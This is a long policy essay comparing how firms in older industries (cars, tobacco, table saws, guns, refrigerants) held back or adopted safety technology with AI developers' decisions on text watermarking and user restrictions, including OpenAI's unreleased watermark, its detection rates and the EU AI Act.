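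Some demand for AI comes from large buyers, such as companies, governments and universities. Businesses tend to rely mainly on a single model, so a developer that displeased a large customer could lose nearly all of that customer's AI spending.

But a corporate buyer mainly influences the product it buys. A bank can demand a chatbot that doesn't flatter its staff, and the developer can supply one without changing the consumer version, much as a timber company can certify one forest and log another as before. The bank also has little reason of its own to care whether students can detect a watermark. Campaigners might be able to change this, since Home Depot had little reason to care about old-growth forest until activists protested on its roofs.

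ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users mostly deal with OpenAI directly rather than through a retailer. The closest equivalent may be Apple's and Google's app stores, which decide which chatbot apps people can install on most phones. If both stores required an age check or a limit on flattery, a developer could not gain customers there by leaving it out, and fewer people would switch to unrestricted apps. The stores would have less power than Home Depot had over wood, because people can also use chatbots in a web browser. Google also develops its own chatbot, so it would be setting rules for itself and its competitors.

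## Court and company records of safety technology held back in older industries

An agreement between Apple and Google to require age checks would spread a safeguard. Rivals can also agree to hold one back, as the US government accused American carmakers of doing in 1969. Court files, company memos and official statements show some of the reasons in that case and four others. Each case tests a different condition.

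| Industry and safeguard | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cars: pollution-control devices | Rivals cooperate | The carmakers settled a government lawsuit without admitting anything |
| Cigarettes: Liggett's palladium cigarette | Selling a safer product may look like an admission | Liggett never sold it |
| Table saws: SawStop's blade brake | One company owns the patents | SawStop sells it, but the US regulator dropped a plan to require such a system |
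| Guns: Smith & Wesson's safety agreement | One company acts alone | Customers boycotted the company, which later abandoned the agreement |
| Refrigerants: DuPont's phase-out of CFCs | The company has a substitute to sell | DuPont announced the phase-out in 1988 |

These five cases can't show how often companies hold safeguards back. They are well known because they led to lawsuits or public arguments, and lawsuits over-represent safeguards that companies rejected. The same industries adopted many other safety devices without dispute. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to list every safety technology available to an industry at some date, before knowing what became of each, and then follow them all.

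### Carmakers that agreed to move together

In 1951 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. A driver who paid for a cleaner car would still breathe the same air as everyone else, so carmakers expected few customers to want one.

In 1955 the members of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, who made about 99% of American vehicles, agreed to share their patents on pollution-control devices royalty-free. If one of them bought a patent from an outsider for more than $300, any other member that wanted to use it had to share the cost. Sharing patents can help a safety device spread. The companies had used a similar arrangement for sealed-beam headlights, partly to make sure that several suppliers could produce them.

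Carmakers agreed not to offer a pollution-control device to the public unless all of them consented, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). The agreement kept a company that invented a device from gaining a lead over those that had not.

In the two-firm game, neither firm adopts the safeguard even without an agreement, but the carmakers may have needed one because they expected a law. A company that announced a working device would have made it harder for the others to tell regulators that the technology wasn't ready, and it could have been the first to sell cars that met the new rules. An internal association document from 1954 mentions that one company might keep quiet and then "scoop" the rest.

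That document is among the evidence in a memorandum that Congressman Phillip Burton published in the Congressional Record (1971). Burton described the memorandum as a confidential Justice Department paper recommending criminal charges. It quotes a General Motors research manager who wrote that exhaust devices "cannot be justified on a business basis" and that only a law requiring them offered any hope of a return. But the memorandum is a prosecutor's case that was never tested at trial. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the department filed a civil lawsuit instead.

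TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the government's lawsuit focused on a "blow-by" device, which feeds unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost the customer $5 to $10 and came with every car from the 1963 models onwards. The government alleged that the carmakers could have installed it a year earlier but had agreed to wait. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said that such charges would discourage joint work on pollution.

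The government and the carmakers settled in October 1969. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, several states and cities wanted the settlement to include an admission of liability, which would have helped them claim triple damages, but the carmakers refused to sign one. The alleged delay therefore remains unproved, although the patent agreement is well documented.

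States, cities and private plaintiffs then asked the court to make the companies fit pollution-control devices to older cars. The court dismissed 34 of these lawsuits in 1973. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay the devices, but ruled that antitrust law exists to restore competition, not to clean the air. By then even the plaintiffs said the carmakers were "competing like crazy" on pollution control. Stricter pollution laws may have contributed more to that competition than the settlement did.

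A later version of the settlement, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), banned agreements to delay installation but allowed otherwise lawful joint research. AI companies could likewise share research on a safeguard without agreeing to wait for each other to launch it.

### Liggett's palladium cigarette

In the 1950s Ernst Wynder found that painting condensed cigarette smoke on mice gave them tumours. The tobacco company Liggett & Myers had the experiment repeated, got the same result, and began to look for a safer cigarette. Its researchers added palladium to the tobacco as a catalyst to destroy cancer-causing compounds in the smoke. This reduced tumours in mice, according to SourceWatch's *Palladium cigarette*.

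Liggett dropped its project to develop a safer cigarette in about 1979, after more than 20 years of work. James Mold, the company's former assistant research director, testified that it feared litigation. He said managers thought selling such a cigarette "would seriously indict them", according to SourceWatch's *James D. Mold*.

Liggett had a strong commercial reason to go ahead with the new cigarette. The company was struggling and had seen the product as a way to save its business, according to *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*, a news report republished by the Media Awareness Project. Most of the smokers Liggett could hope to win were buying other companies' brands, so the new cigarette would have taken few sales from its old ones.

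L, the fall in expected legal costs in the profit test, can be negative if launching a safer product might be treated as an admission that the old one was dangerous. Suppose a safer cigarette would save a company $20 million a year in future claims, but launching it would raise the chance of losing $5 billion in existing claims from 2% to 4%. The expected cost of those claims would rise by $100 million, so the company would be $80 million worse off in the first year, even if the new cigarette cost nothing to make and lost no customers.

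US courts normally don't let an injured person use a later repair as proof that the owner had been careless, since owners might otherwise avoid making repairs. But Givelber (2005) notes in *Pure Smoke* that the rule has many exceptions, so it offered tobacco companies uncertain protection.

Other tobacco companies had the same fear. In 1966 a lawyer for American Tobacco warned its scientists that a jury might treat the company's own animal experiments as an admission that such experiments had meaning. In 1980 a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds told marketing staff not to "sell a safer, better, smarter cigarette". When Reynolds later developed Premier, a cigarette that did not burn its tobacco, it told the US Food and Drug Administration that it would make no health claims. SourceWatch's *Project XA* explains that calling one cigarette safer would have been an indictment of the rest. A company that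 can't tell customers why its new product is better also gives up much of the extra profit it could earn from people who value safety.

Givelber doubts that the law required so much caution. A company that knows how to make a product safer and doesn't do it also risks liability for every later injury. British American Tobacco maintained that nobody had proved smoking caused disease, even though lawsuits were much less likely in Britain, where the losing side pays the winner's costs. This suggests that companies also denied the danger to protect their sales. But in 1980, British American Tobacco considered admitting that smoking probably harmed some heavy smokers, and according to an internal memo, the American legal position held it back.

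Pressure from competitors may also have contributed. Jones Day, a law firm that worked for the industry, wrote in a review of company documents that Liggett had cancelled its plans because of litigation fears and its competitors. The review examined how the documents might be used in court, so this may be the argument the lawyers expected plaintiffs to make. Tobacco companies also had an informal agreement not to produce a safer cigarette, though Givelber writes that they often broke it.

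Fear of an admission was probably a major reason for Liggett's decision, but perhaps not enough on its own. Mold was describing what his superiors thought, and cigarette makers denied putting avoiding liability ahead of their customers' welfare. It is also uncertain how many lives the cigarette would have saved. Fewer tumours in mice don't guarantee less cancer in people, and the US Institute of Medicine has warned that smokers who believe a product is safer may put off quitting.

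### SawStop's blade brake

A table saw with SawStop's brake runs a small electrical signal through the blade. When a finger touches the blade, the signal changes, and the brake stops the blade and drops it below the table. Unlike a car's pollution device, the brake protects the person who buys or uses the saw, so customers have an obvious reason to pay for it.

SawStop's founders offered to license the brake to the large tool manufacturers. The manufacturers declined, and SawStop then made its own saws. The manufacturers objected to the price, since an extra $150 would double the price of a $150 saw but add only 5% to the price of a $3,000 one. They also worried about false triggering, because wet wood conducts electricity and can set off the brake. Each time it fires, the user has to replace the brake cartridge and usually the blade. SawStop later sued the manufacturers, alleging that they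 had agreed among themselves to reject the technology. They denied this, and the case ended without a trial.

SawStop's patents also limited the alternatives. Bosch developed Reaxx, a system that pulls the blade out of the way without damaging it. SawStop, which wanted safer saws to become standard, sued for patent infringement and ended Reaxx sales in the United States. The companies eventually reached an agreement, but Bosch never resumed sales, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. Felder, another manufacturer, sells a system that retracts the blade before contact, but only on industrial saws that cost $15,000 or more.

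On 15 April 2003, SawStop's founders asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require protection against blade injuries, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). The commission began work on a rule in 2011 and proposed one in 2017, when its preliminary view was that the industry's voluntary standard, which relied on a blade guard, did not adequately address these injuries. It proposed a revised version in 2023.

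The delay was costly if the National Consumers League, which supports the rule, is right about the number of injuries. It estimates that saw blades injure 54,850 Americans a year and cause 4,000 amputations, at a cost to society of more than $4 billion, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. That is about $73,000 per injury. Injured users and their insurers bear most of this cost, so manufacturers have less reason to prevent the injuries.

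The CPSC withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, more than 22 years after the petition, so any future rule would need a new proposal (CPSC 2025). Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said in a CPSC announcement that the agency would not spend resources on rules that reduce consumer choice or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. The Federal Trade Commission had also recommended against the saw rule. One difficulty was that requiring the brake might have forced manufacturers to pay a competitor to use it. A commissioner had complained in 2023 that important questions about the patents remained unanswered.

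It is hard to tell how much the manufacturers' practical objections mattered compared with the royalties, because both would have led to the same decision.

### Smith & Wesson acts alone

In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest American gun manufacturer, made an agreement with the US government and several states and cities. No law required this, but the agreement protected the company from lawsuits it faced. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Clinton Administration and State and Local Governments Reach Breakthrough Gun Safety Agreement*, the company promised to fit locks and other child-safety devices to all its guns, add "smart gun" technology to new handgun designs and bar sales without a background check.

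Three days after the announcement, the National Rifle Association's *The Smith & Wesson Sellout* (2000) accused Smith & Wesson of "craven self-interest" and of deserting its competitors. Pro-gun groups boycotted the company. Some shops stopped selling its products because they objected to a manufacturer telling them how to do business, according to Handloader's *Smith & Wesson*. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement* reports that the boycott nearly bankrupted the company. Smith & Wesson later abandoned its promises, and HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* reports that sales rose.

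In the two-firm game, a firm that adopts a safeguard alone loses customers because they prefer the rival's product. Smith & Wesson seems instead to have lost many of its customers because of its deal with the government. According to the Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker*, the company already supplied trigger locks with all its handguns before the deal. The locks had not caused a revolt, so customers were probably punishing the company for the deal itself and the wider sales controls that came with it. A company that tested only its customers' reaction to the safety device would have missed most of this loss.

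The government tried to make it worthwhile for Smith & Wesson to act alone by offering it preference in public contracts and relief from the lawsuits. The company said that without the settlement, legal fees would have put it out of business within a year. David Kopel, a critic of the agreement, doubts that this pressure explains the decision, because other gun makers faced similar pressure and did not settle. In *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I*, he argues that the terms would change little at Smith & Wesson but could destroy competitors if the government imposed them on everyone. If he is right, the company may have hoped to gain from a rule that raised its rivals' costs, but it bore the costs alone because the rivals did not join.

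This is good evidence that retaliation can reverse a safety commitment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of acting first. If every large gun maker had signed, buyers would have had fewer alternatives, but they might still have been angry with all the companies that signed.

### DuPont gives up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and helped make foam packaging, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. For DuPont, the world's largest producer, giving up CFCs meant losing all sales of them, an extreme case of a safety measure that reduces demand for a firm's own product.

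Governments had agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, but the treaty did not yet require DuPont to stop making them. In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop, and its chairman refused in March. That month a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer over the Northern Hemisphere had shrunk by 1.7 to 3%. Three weeks after refusing, DuPont announced that it would stop production as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

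DuPont presented the decision as a response to the new science. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas wrote that the company considered the treaty the best way to act on such findings and aimed to phase out the most damaging CFCs by the end of the century. Critics pointed to the company's substitutes for CFCs. Greenpeace's critique, *Du Pont*, quotes Mostafa Tolba, a former head of the UN Environment Programme, who said the industry backed the treaty because the patents on CFCs had expired and companies could now sell "new, more profitable compounds".

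A substitute may be worth little to its maker until a law restricts the old product. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year by selling 100 million pounds of an old chemical at a margin of 10 cents a pound. It could earn $20 million by selling 40 million pounds of a safer one at a margin of 50 cents, but customers won't pay the higher price while they can buy the old chemical from a rival. The company would lose $10 million a year if only it withdrew the old chemical, but would gain $10 million a year if a treaty made every producer withdraw it.

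Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's money in the air*, argue that DuPont's economic interests helped shape the Montreal Protocol, along with the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers a market for new chemicals.

The timing supports both explanations. DuPont's prospects for selling substitutes can't have changed much in three weeks, but the scientific evidence did, so the panel's report probably explains why DuPont acted that month. The substitutes help explain why it could afford to. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, company officials said alternatives for key uses were at least five years away, and foreign producers were trying to develop them too. DuPont was betting that it would win a large share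 of the new market.

DuPont also wanted to control the pace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, it gave no timetable when it announced the phase-out, whereas 15 makers of foam food containers promised soon afterwards to switch to safer chemicals by the end of the year. In January 1990 DuPont testified that bringing the end of CFCs forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. A slower phase-out would have given the company more time to develop substitutes and keep earning money from its existing factories.

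### Which companies each motive affects

The fear that a safer product will be treated as an admission about the old one mainly affects companies that have already sold a more dangerous version. Liggett had decades of past customers who might sue, but SawStop had never sold a saw without the brake and could advertise its safety freely. A new AI company could likewise promote a less flattering chatbot without casting doubt on an older one of its own. An established developer that explains why its new chatbot is safer may help people who are suing over the old one, though OpenAI publicly admitted its mistake after releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o.

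Customers can retaliate against a company only if they notice what it has done and care enough to act together. Gun owners had the NRA to organise them, and shops that could refuse to stock the guns. Students who dislike a watermark have no such organisation, but they can switch chatbots individually.

Having a substitute to sell can turn a company from an opponent of regulation into a supporter, but its rivals may not follow. DuPont's competitors could develop their own replacements for CFCs, so they could also gain from a treaty. But a rule requiring blade brakes on table saws could have benefited one patent holder at its competitors' expense. An AI developer that sold watermark detectors to schools might welcome a law requiring every chatbot to mark its text, and the law would probably meet less resistance if other companies could also make the detectors.

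## OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

OpenAI had a tool that schools could have used to identify essays written by ChatGPT, but it chose not to release it. The Wall Street Journal first reported this in August 2024. OpenAI had started work on the tool two years earlier and had argued about releasing it ever since, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* adds that the tool had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents, the tool was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text.

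No law required OpenAI to use the watermark, and its managers had survey evidence on how customers might react. The case therefore closely resembles the choice in the profit test, although outsiders know about it mainly from leaked documents.

### How the watermark works

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed the watermark at OpenAI in autumn 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it, according to Aaronson's *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*. In an example from Anthropic, a chatbot has written "The weather today was cold and", and "overcast" and "grey" are equally suitable next words. The chatbot would normally use a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, it uses a secret key and the few preceding words to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate, then picks the word with the higher number. These numbers change with the preceding words,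 so the chatbot still picks "overcast" half the time.

When one word is more likely than the other, the chatbot raises each word's number r to the power 1/p, where p is the word's probability, and picks the word with the larger result. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.8 and a number of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.2 and a number of 0.7. The results are 0.42 and 0.17, so the chatbot picks "overcast" despite its lower number. Over many sentences, this rule selects each word exactly as often as the chatbot would have without the watermark.

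The detector needs the text and the key, but not the user's question. A simplified version calculates the number for each word and averages them. Human writing averages about 0.5, because the writer didn't know the key. When a chatbot chooses between two equally likely words, the chosen word's number averages 0.67. If half the words in a 200-word passage were choices of this kind and the other half had no alternative, the passage would average about 0.58. A human passage of that length would score that high by chance about once in 40,000 times. A 20-word human passage would do so about one time in ten, which is why the 99.9% figure applies only to longer texts.

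### What OpenAI asked its users

A survey commissioned by OpenAI in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users that month. Of those users, 69% believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations, and almost 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's passage on both surveys in *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*.

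The two surveys don't conflict. The general public includes teachers and others who would like to catch cheats, but OpenAI earns its money from its users.

OpenAI asked users about the case in the two-firm game where it adopts the safeguard and its rival does not. Some of the 30% who said they would use ChatGPT less would presumably have moved to the rival, and they would have had less reason to leave if every chatbot marked its text. OpenAI could have estimated how many by asking the same question about a rival that also used watermarks. If 10% had still said they would use ChatGPT less, the other 20% would have been responding to the rival's lack of a watermark. People often leave out the rival when they retell the story. The Verge's summary, for example, says only that some users would use ChatGPT less if it included watermarks.

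Total use could fall by less than 30%, depending on how much those users cut back. Assuming their current use is average, total use would fall by about 3% if they each cut back by a tenth, and by 15% if they cut back by half.

Respondents may have overstated how likely they were to leave, because saying so in a survey takes little effort, while actually leaving means finding another chatbot that is as good and has no watermark. Most users also have no teacher checking their text, and they might have forgotten about a pattern they couldn't see. But the survey could also have understated the loss. Infosecurity Magazine describes the respondents as loyal users, who would be slower to leave than most, and some students may not have wanted to admit that they cheat. On balance, the real loss was probably smaller than the survey suggested, but only a long test with a working detector that teachers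 could use could have measured it.

### The case against releasing it

OpenAI publicly gave reasons other than lost customers for not releasing the watermark. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* mentions the watermark's possible effects on non-native English speakers and the risk that people would get around it.

According to AI in Arabia, OpenAI found that the watermark survived local changes such as paraphrasing but held up poorly when text was translated or when another AI model reworded all of it. Aaronson says a user can evade it even more easily by asking the chatbot to put emojis between the words and then deleting them. The key numbers each candidate using the preceding words. Deleting the emojis changes what precedes each word, so the detector calculates the wrong numbers.

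Independent tests of a similar watermark support OpenAI on this point. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025, updated 2026) tested Google's SynthID-Text on one of Google's downloadable models in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*. The detector recognised 82% of 250 watermarked passages and wrongly flagged about 1% of unmarked ones. After a second model without a watermark paraphrased the passages, the detector recognised only 7%.

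The concern about non-native speakers is harder to solve with better engineering. A student might write an essay in Arabic and have a chatbot translate it into English. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, and that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The detector would correctly detect a chatbot's involvement, but a teacher could wrongly conclude that the student hadn't written the essay. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that professionals could also have this problem, since a press release that a communications team wrote itself could carry an AI signature after Claude tidies it up.

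The detector can also be wrong. OpenAI has published error rates for textGrain, a newer watermark it launched in October 2026. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text, it found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in 95% of passages twice as long, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. The watermark was also much harder to detect in mathematical text, because such text leaves fewer words to choose between.

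Suppose 300 of 1,000 students submitted essays written by a chatbot. At a detection rate of 95%, a teacher would catch 285 of them and wrongly accuse 7 of the other 700, so about 2% of the accusations would be false. If the 300 students each changed a quarter of the words and detection fell to 17%, the teacher would catch 51 and still wrongly accuse 7, so 12% of the accusations would be false. Students who evade the watermark therefore make the remaining accusations less reliable.

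False accusations become a bigger problem when watermarked text is rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 of a million documents carry a watermark. A detector that finds 90% of them and flags only 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 documents correctly and 999 wrongly.

### Did fear of losing customers decide it?

Aaronson writes that OpenAI's leaders were "worried mostly about risks to the product", meaning that customers would dislike the watermark and leave for a competitor without one. He was at the company and designed the watermark, so he knew the project well, but he also wanted OpenAI to use it and may have given too little weight to the objections. Infosecurity Magazine also calls the loss of users a primary concern, but not the only one.

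The commercial and technical reasons are connected. If students can easily remove the watermark, it catches fewer of them but also gives them less reason to leave ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore have rejected the watermark over a fairly small loss because it expected to gain even less. Willison similarly argues that watermarking is ineffective against determined cheats while other chatbots don't use it, but still puts the company that adopts it at a disadvantage.

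OpenAI's later decisions don't settle the matter either. In October 2026, it began watermarking text by default only in the EU, where the law also binds its competitors. It may have limited the default to the EU because it feared losing customers, or because it thought text watermarks did little good and wanted to do no more than the law required. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

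OpenAI was quicker to watermark images and audio than text. It added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and gave the public a tool to check both, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Image watermarks tend to be more durable. In a small test by Nemecek and colleagues, 19 of 20 altered images and videos kept a detectable watermark, compared with 1 of 20 altered texts and audio clips. But students also have less to fear from a watermark on an image than from one on an essay, so OpenAI's different treatment of images and text fits both explanations.

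Fear of losing customers was probably the main reason OpenAI didn't release the watermark, given Aaronson's account and the question OpenAI chose to ask its users. The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI would have released it without that fear.

### Why Google could act

Google had put a similar watermark into its Gemini chatbot by October 2024. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes the company's researchers, who believed it was the first text watermark deployed at scale. That year, they reported in *Nature* on a live test of about 20 million Gemini responses. Google compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on answers with and without the watermark. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and people who compared the two side by side saw no difference in quality.

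The test is good evidence that the watermark didn't make Gemini's answers worse, but it provides little evidence about the loss that OpenAI feared. Users rated an answer for its content, and a student who clicked thumbs-up had no way of knowing whether a teacher would later detect the watermark. Measuring that loss would have required telling users about the watermark and giving their teachers the detector.

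Google avoided most of the problem by restricting access to the detector, so a student who used Gemini had little reason to switch to ChatGPT. Aaronson writes that the restriction also made the watermark of limited use to his academic colleagues, who had been begging him for a way to catch students using AI. OpenAI could have launched its watermark on the same terms and probably lost few customers, but teachers would have gained little.

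Google may also have had less to lose, since most of its revenue comes from advertising, while OpenAI depends much more on its chatbot. As a search company, Google also benefits from recognising its own AI's text on the web. These differences may explain Google's decision, but there is no direct evidence that they do. Google's experience shows that a company can mark text without an obvious loss as long as few people can detect the mark.

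### Commitments and laws that left out text

In July 2023, before the Journal's story, OpenAI and six other companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on AI safety that mentioned watermarking. Eight more companies followed in September. The detailed text covered only audio and visual content, so OpenAI could withhold its text watermark without breaking its commitment. Nemecek and colleagues note that in 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had also called for work on watermarks, so a company that had invested in a text watermark because it expected a federal rule would have been disappointed.

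Aaronson had hoped California would solve the collective action problem by requiring every company to watermark its output. The state's AI Transparency Act, which the governor signed in September 2024, covers images, video and audio but exempts text. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but legislators postponed it to 2 August to match the EU's timetable.

The EU's AI Act covers text, and since 2 December 2026 its Article 50 has applied to older systems as well as new ones. Very short text is exempt, according to Information Age. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, enough to outweigh the loss of many students' subscriptions.

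The Act is less specific about how well the mark has to work. It requires marks to be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the European Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, so companies have to combine several. The Act also doesn't require students to disclose that they used a chatbot. According to another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, the duty to disclose AI-written text generally applies only to text published to inform the public about certain topics of public interest. It doesn't apply if someone has properly reviewed the text and takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

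### Who marks text now, and who can check it

By December 2026 the three best-known chatbots all had a text watermark in at least some markets.

| Company | Text it marks | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's text, since 2024 or earlier | People whose application Google accepts |
| Anthropic | Text from Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, worldwide, with older models to follow | Selected organisations, with wider access planned |
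| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU, since October 2026; elsewhere only if a business customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

In June, OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) announced the company's support for the EU's code of practice. United Nations University calls Anthropic's worldwide marking a choice rather than a legal obligation, although Anthropic gave an engineering reason for it.

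From August to October 2026, Anthropic watermarked its new models' text and OpenAI didn't yet do so by default. In 2023, OpenAI had asked its users about the reverse situation, in which it watermarked text and a rival didn't. The 2026 period was a poor test of their answers because teachers generally couldn't use Anthropic's detector, and the watermark arrived with new models that may have changed demand for other reasons.

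Some people objected to Anthropic's watermark for reasons other than fear of being caught. Commenters on Aaronson's post discuss an attack by the technology blogger John Gruber, who found it offensive that anything but his own needs should influence the text a chatbot writes for him. Gruber also doubted that a detectable pattern could leave the quality of the prose unchanged. Aaronson replied that Gruber had misunderstood the method, since a chatbot already chooses at random among good alternatives and the watermark only changes the source of the randomness. Even if Aaronson is right about quality, a company can lose customers who dislike the idea of a watermark, and Google's live test would have missed such customers if they didn't know about the watermark.

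A law that covers all the large chatbots should reduce such losses, because dissatisfied customers would have fewer alternatives. It may also make watermarking more effective. When Nemecek and colleagues had the second model add its own watermark as it paraphrased, Google's mark again almost vanished, but the detector for the second model's mark recognised 43% of the passages. A student who uses another chatbot to disguise an essay could therefore still be caught if that chatbot also marked its text. But Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* warns that determined cheats can still switch to services that don't use watermarks or to models they can download.

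The main decision left to the companies is who gets the detector. OpenAI's public tool checks images and audio but not text, with the company citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". These risks are real, but restricting the detector also protects sales. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", since people who receive the text learn nothing from the mark. On the day the last EU deadline passed, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) reported that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

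Nemecek and colleagues had predicted much of this. They argue that announcing a watermark improves a company's reputation at little cost, while a durable one that outsiders can check is expensive and may drive away users if competitors offer unmarked text. A public detector also helps people remove the watermark, because they can keep editing until the detector no longer finds it. For sensitive uses such as education, they propose that an accredited auditor should confirm that the watermark is still detectable in at least 90% of texts after ordinary editing, with no more than 1% false alarms. OpenAI's published results suggest that textGrain would fail this test.

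### Counting AI text without exposing individuals

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) proposes a use for watermarks that should worry customers less. A site that hosts scientific papers could use them to estimate how much of its text came from AI without accusing any particular author. Health officials do something similar when they test a city's wastewater to see how far a disease has spread without finding out who is ill.

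Such an estimate can be accurate even when the result for each paper is not. Suppose a detector flags 80% of marked papers and 1% of unmarked ones. If s is the share of papers with a watermark, the share it flags is

0.80s + 0.01(1 − s)

If it flags 1,680 of 10,000 papers, s is 0.2, so about 2,000 papers carried a watermark. About 80 of the flagged papers would be false alarms, but the estimate doesn't require identifying them. It depends on knowing how much people edit. If editing had cut the detection rate to 40% without the site's operators realising, the true share would be about 41%, twice the estimate. The count would also miss text from any chatbot without a watermark.

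In the profit test, this kind of counting keeps the lost margin small, because nobody gets into trouble for the text they submit. But it doesn't tell teachers whether a particular student wrote a particular essay, which many of them wanted to know. OpenAI's detector suits counting better than catching students, since researchers can apply to use it and it doesn't identify the user behind a text.

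## Cases of AI developers restricting users, customers or releases

Watermarking leaves people free to keep using a chatbot, but AI developers have sometimes imposed stronger restrictions by removing a feature, barring a group of people or keeping a finished model off the market. These decisions differ in what the company gave up, what pressure preceded them and whether the restriction lasted. The size of the loss is hardest to establish because only one of the companies has given a figure for its lost revenue.

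### Replika removes erotic chat

The San Francisco company Luka makes Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or, for subscribers, a romantic partner. In February 2023 Luka stopped Replika from having erotic chats. Reuters reported the next month that Replika had 2 million users, including 250,000 subscribers, and that the romantic features cost $69.99 a year. At that price, those subscriptions would bring in about $17.5 million a year. Luka published no figure for cancellations, but losing a tenth of its subscribers would have reduced that revenue by about $1.75 million a year.

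At the start of that month, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Some users had also complained that the chatbot made unwanted sexual advances. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the change was unrelated to the Italian order and that she wanted to set safety standards. Luka may well have been working on the filter already, but the order probably made it more urgent. The order applied only in Italy, so the removal elsewhere was voluntary.

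Many users said their companion had turned cold overnight, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that users felt the chatbot had become someone else and mourned the old one. In late March, Luka let only users who had joined before 1 February 2023 return to the earlier version. In June, it launched a separate dating simulator called Blush.

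Exempting existing customers lets a firm keep part of a safeguard while losing little business. New customers don't miss a feature they never had, so fewer of them leave. But the exemption leaves people who are already attached to the chatbot without the protection, and some of them may need it most.

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly because its chatbot Replika had lacked a working age check. Removing erotic chat would not have prevented the fine, which concerned how Luka handled personal data.

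### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users are teenagers. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and it later offered them interactive stories instead.

Character.AI said that minors made up less than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users, so by its own count the ban affected fewer than 2 million people. That count excludes children who had registered as adults. It also doesn't show how much use or revenue the company lost, because teenagers may have chatted for longer than adults but paid less often. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, told TechCrunch that earlier restrictions had already driven away much of the teenage audience and that he expected more to leave. The company has not published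 figures for either loss.

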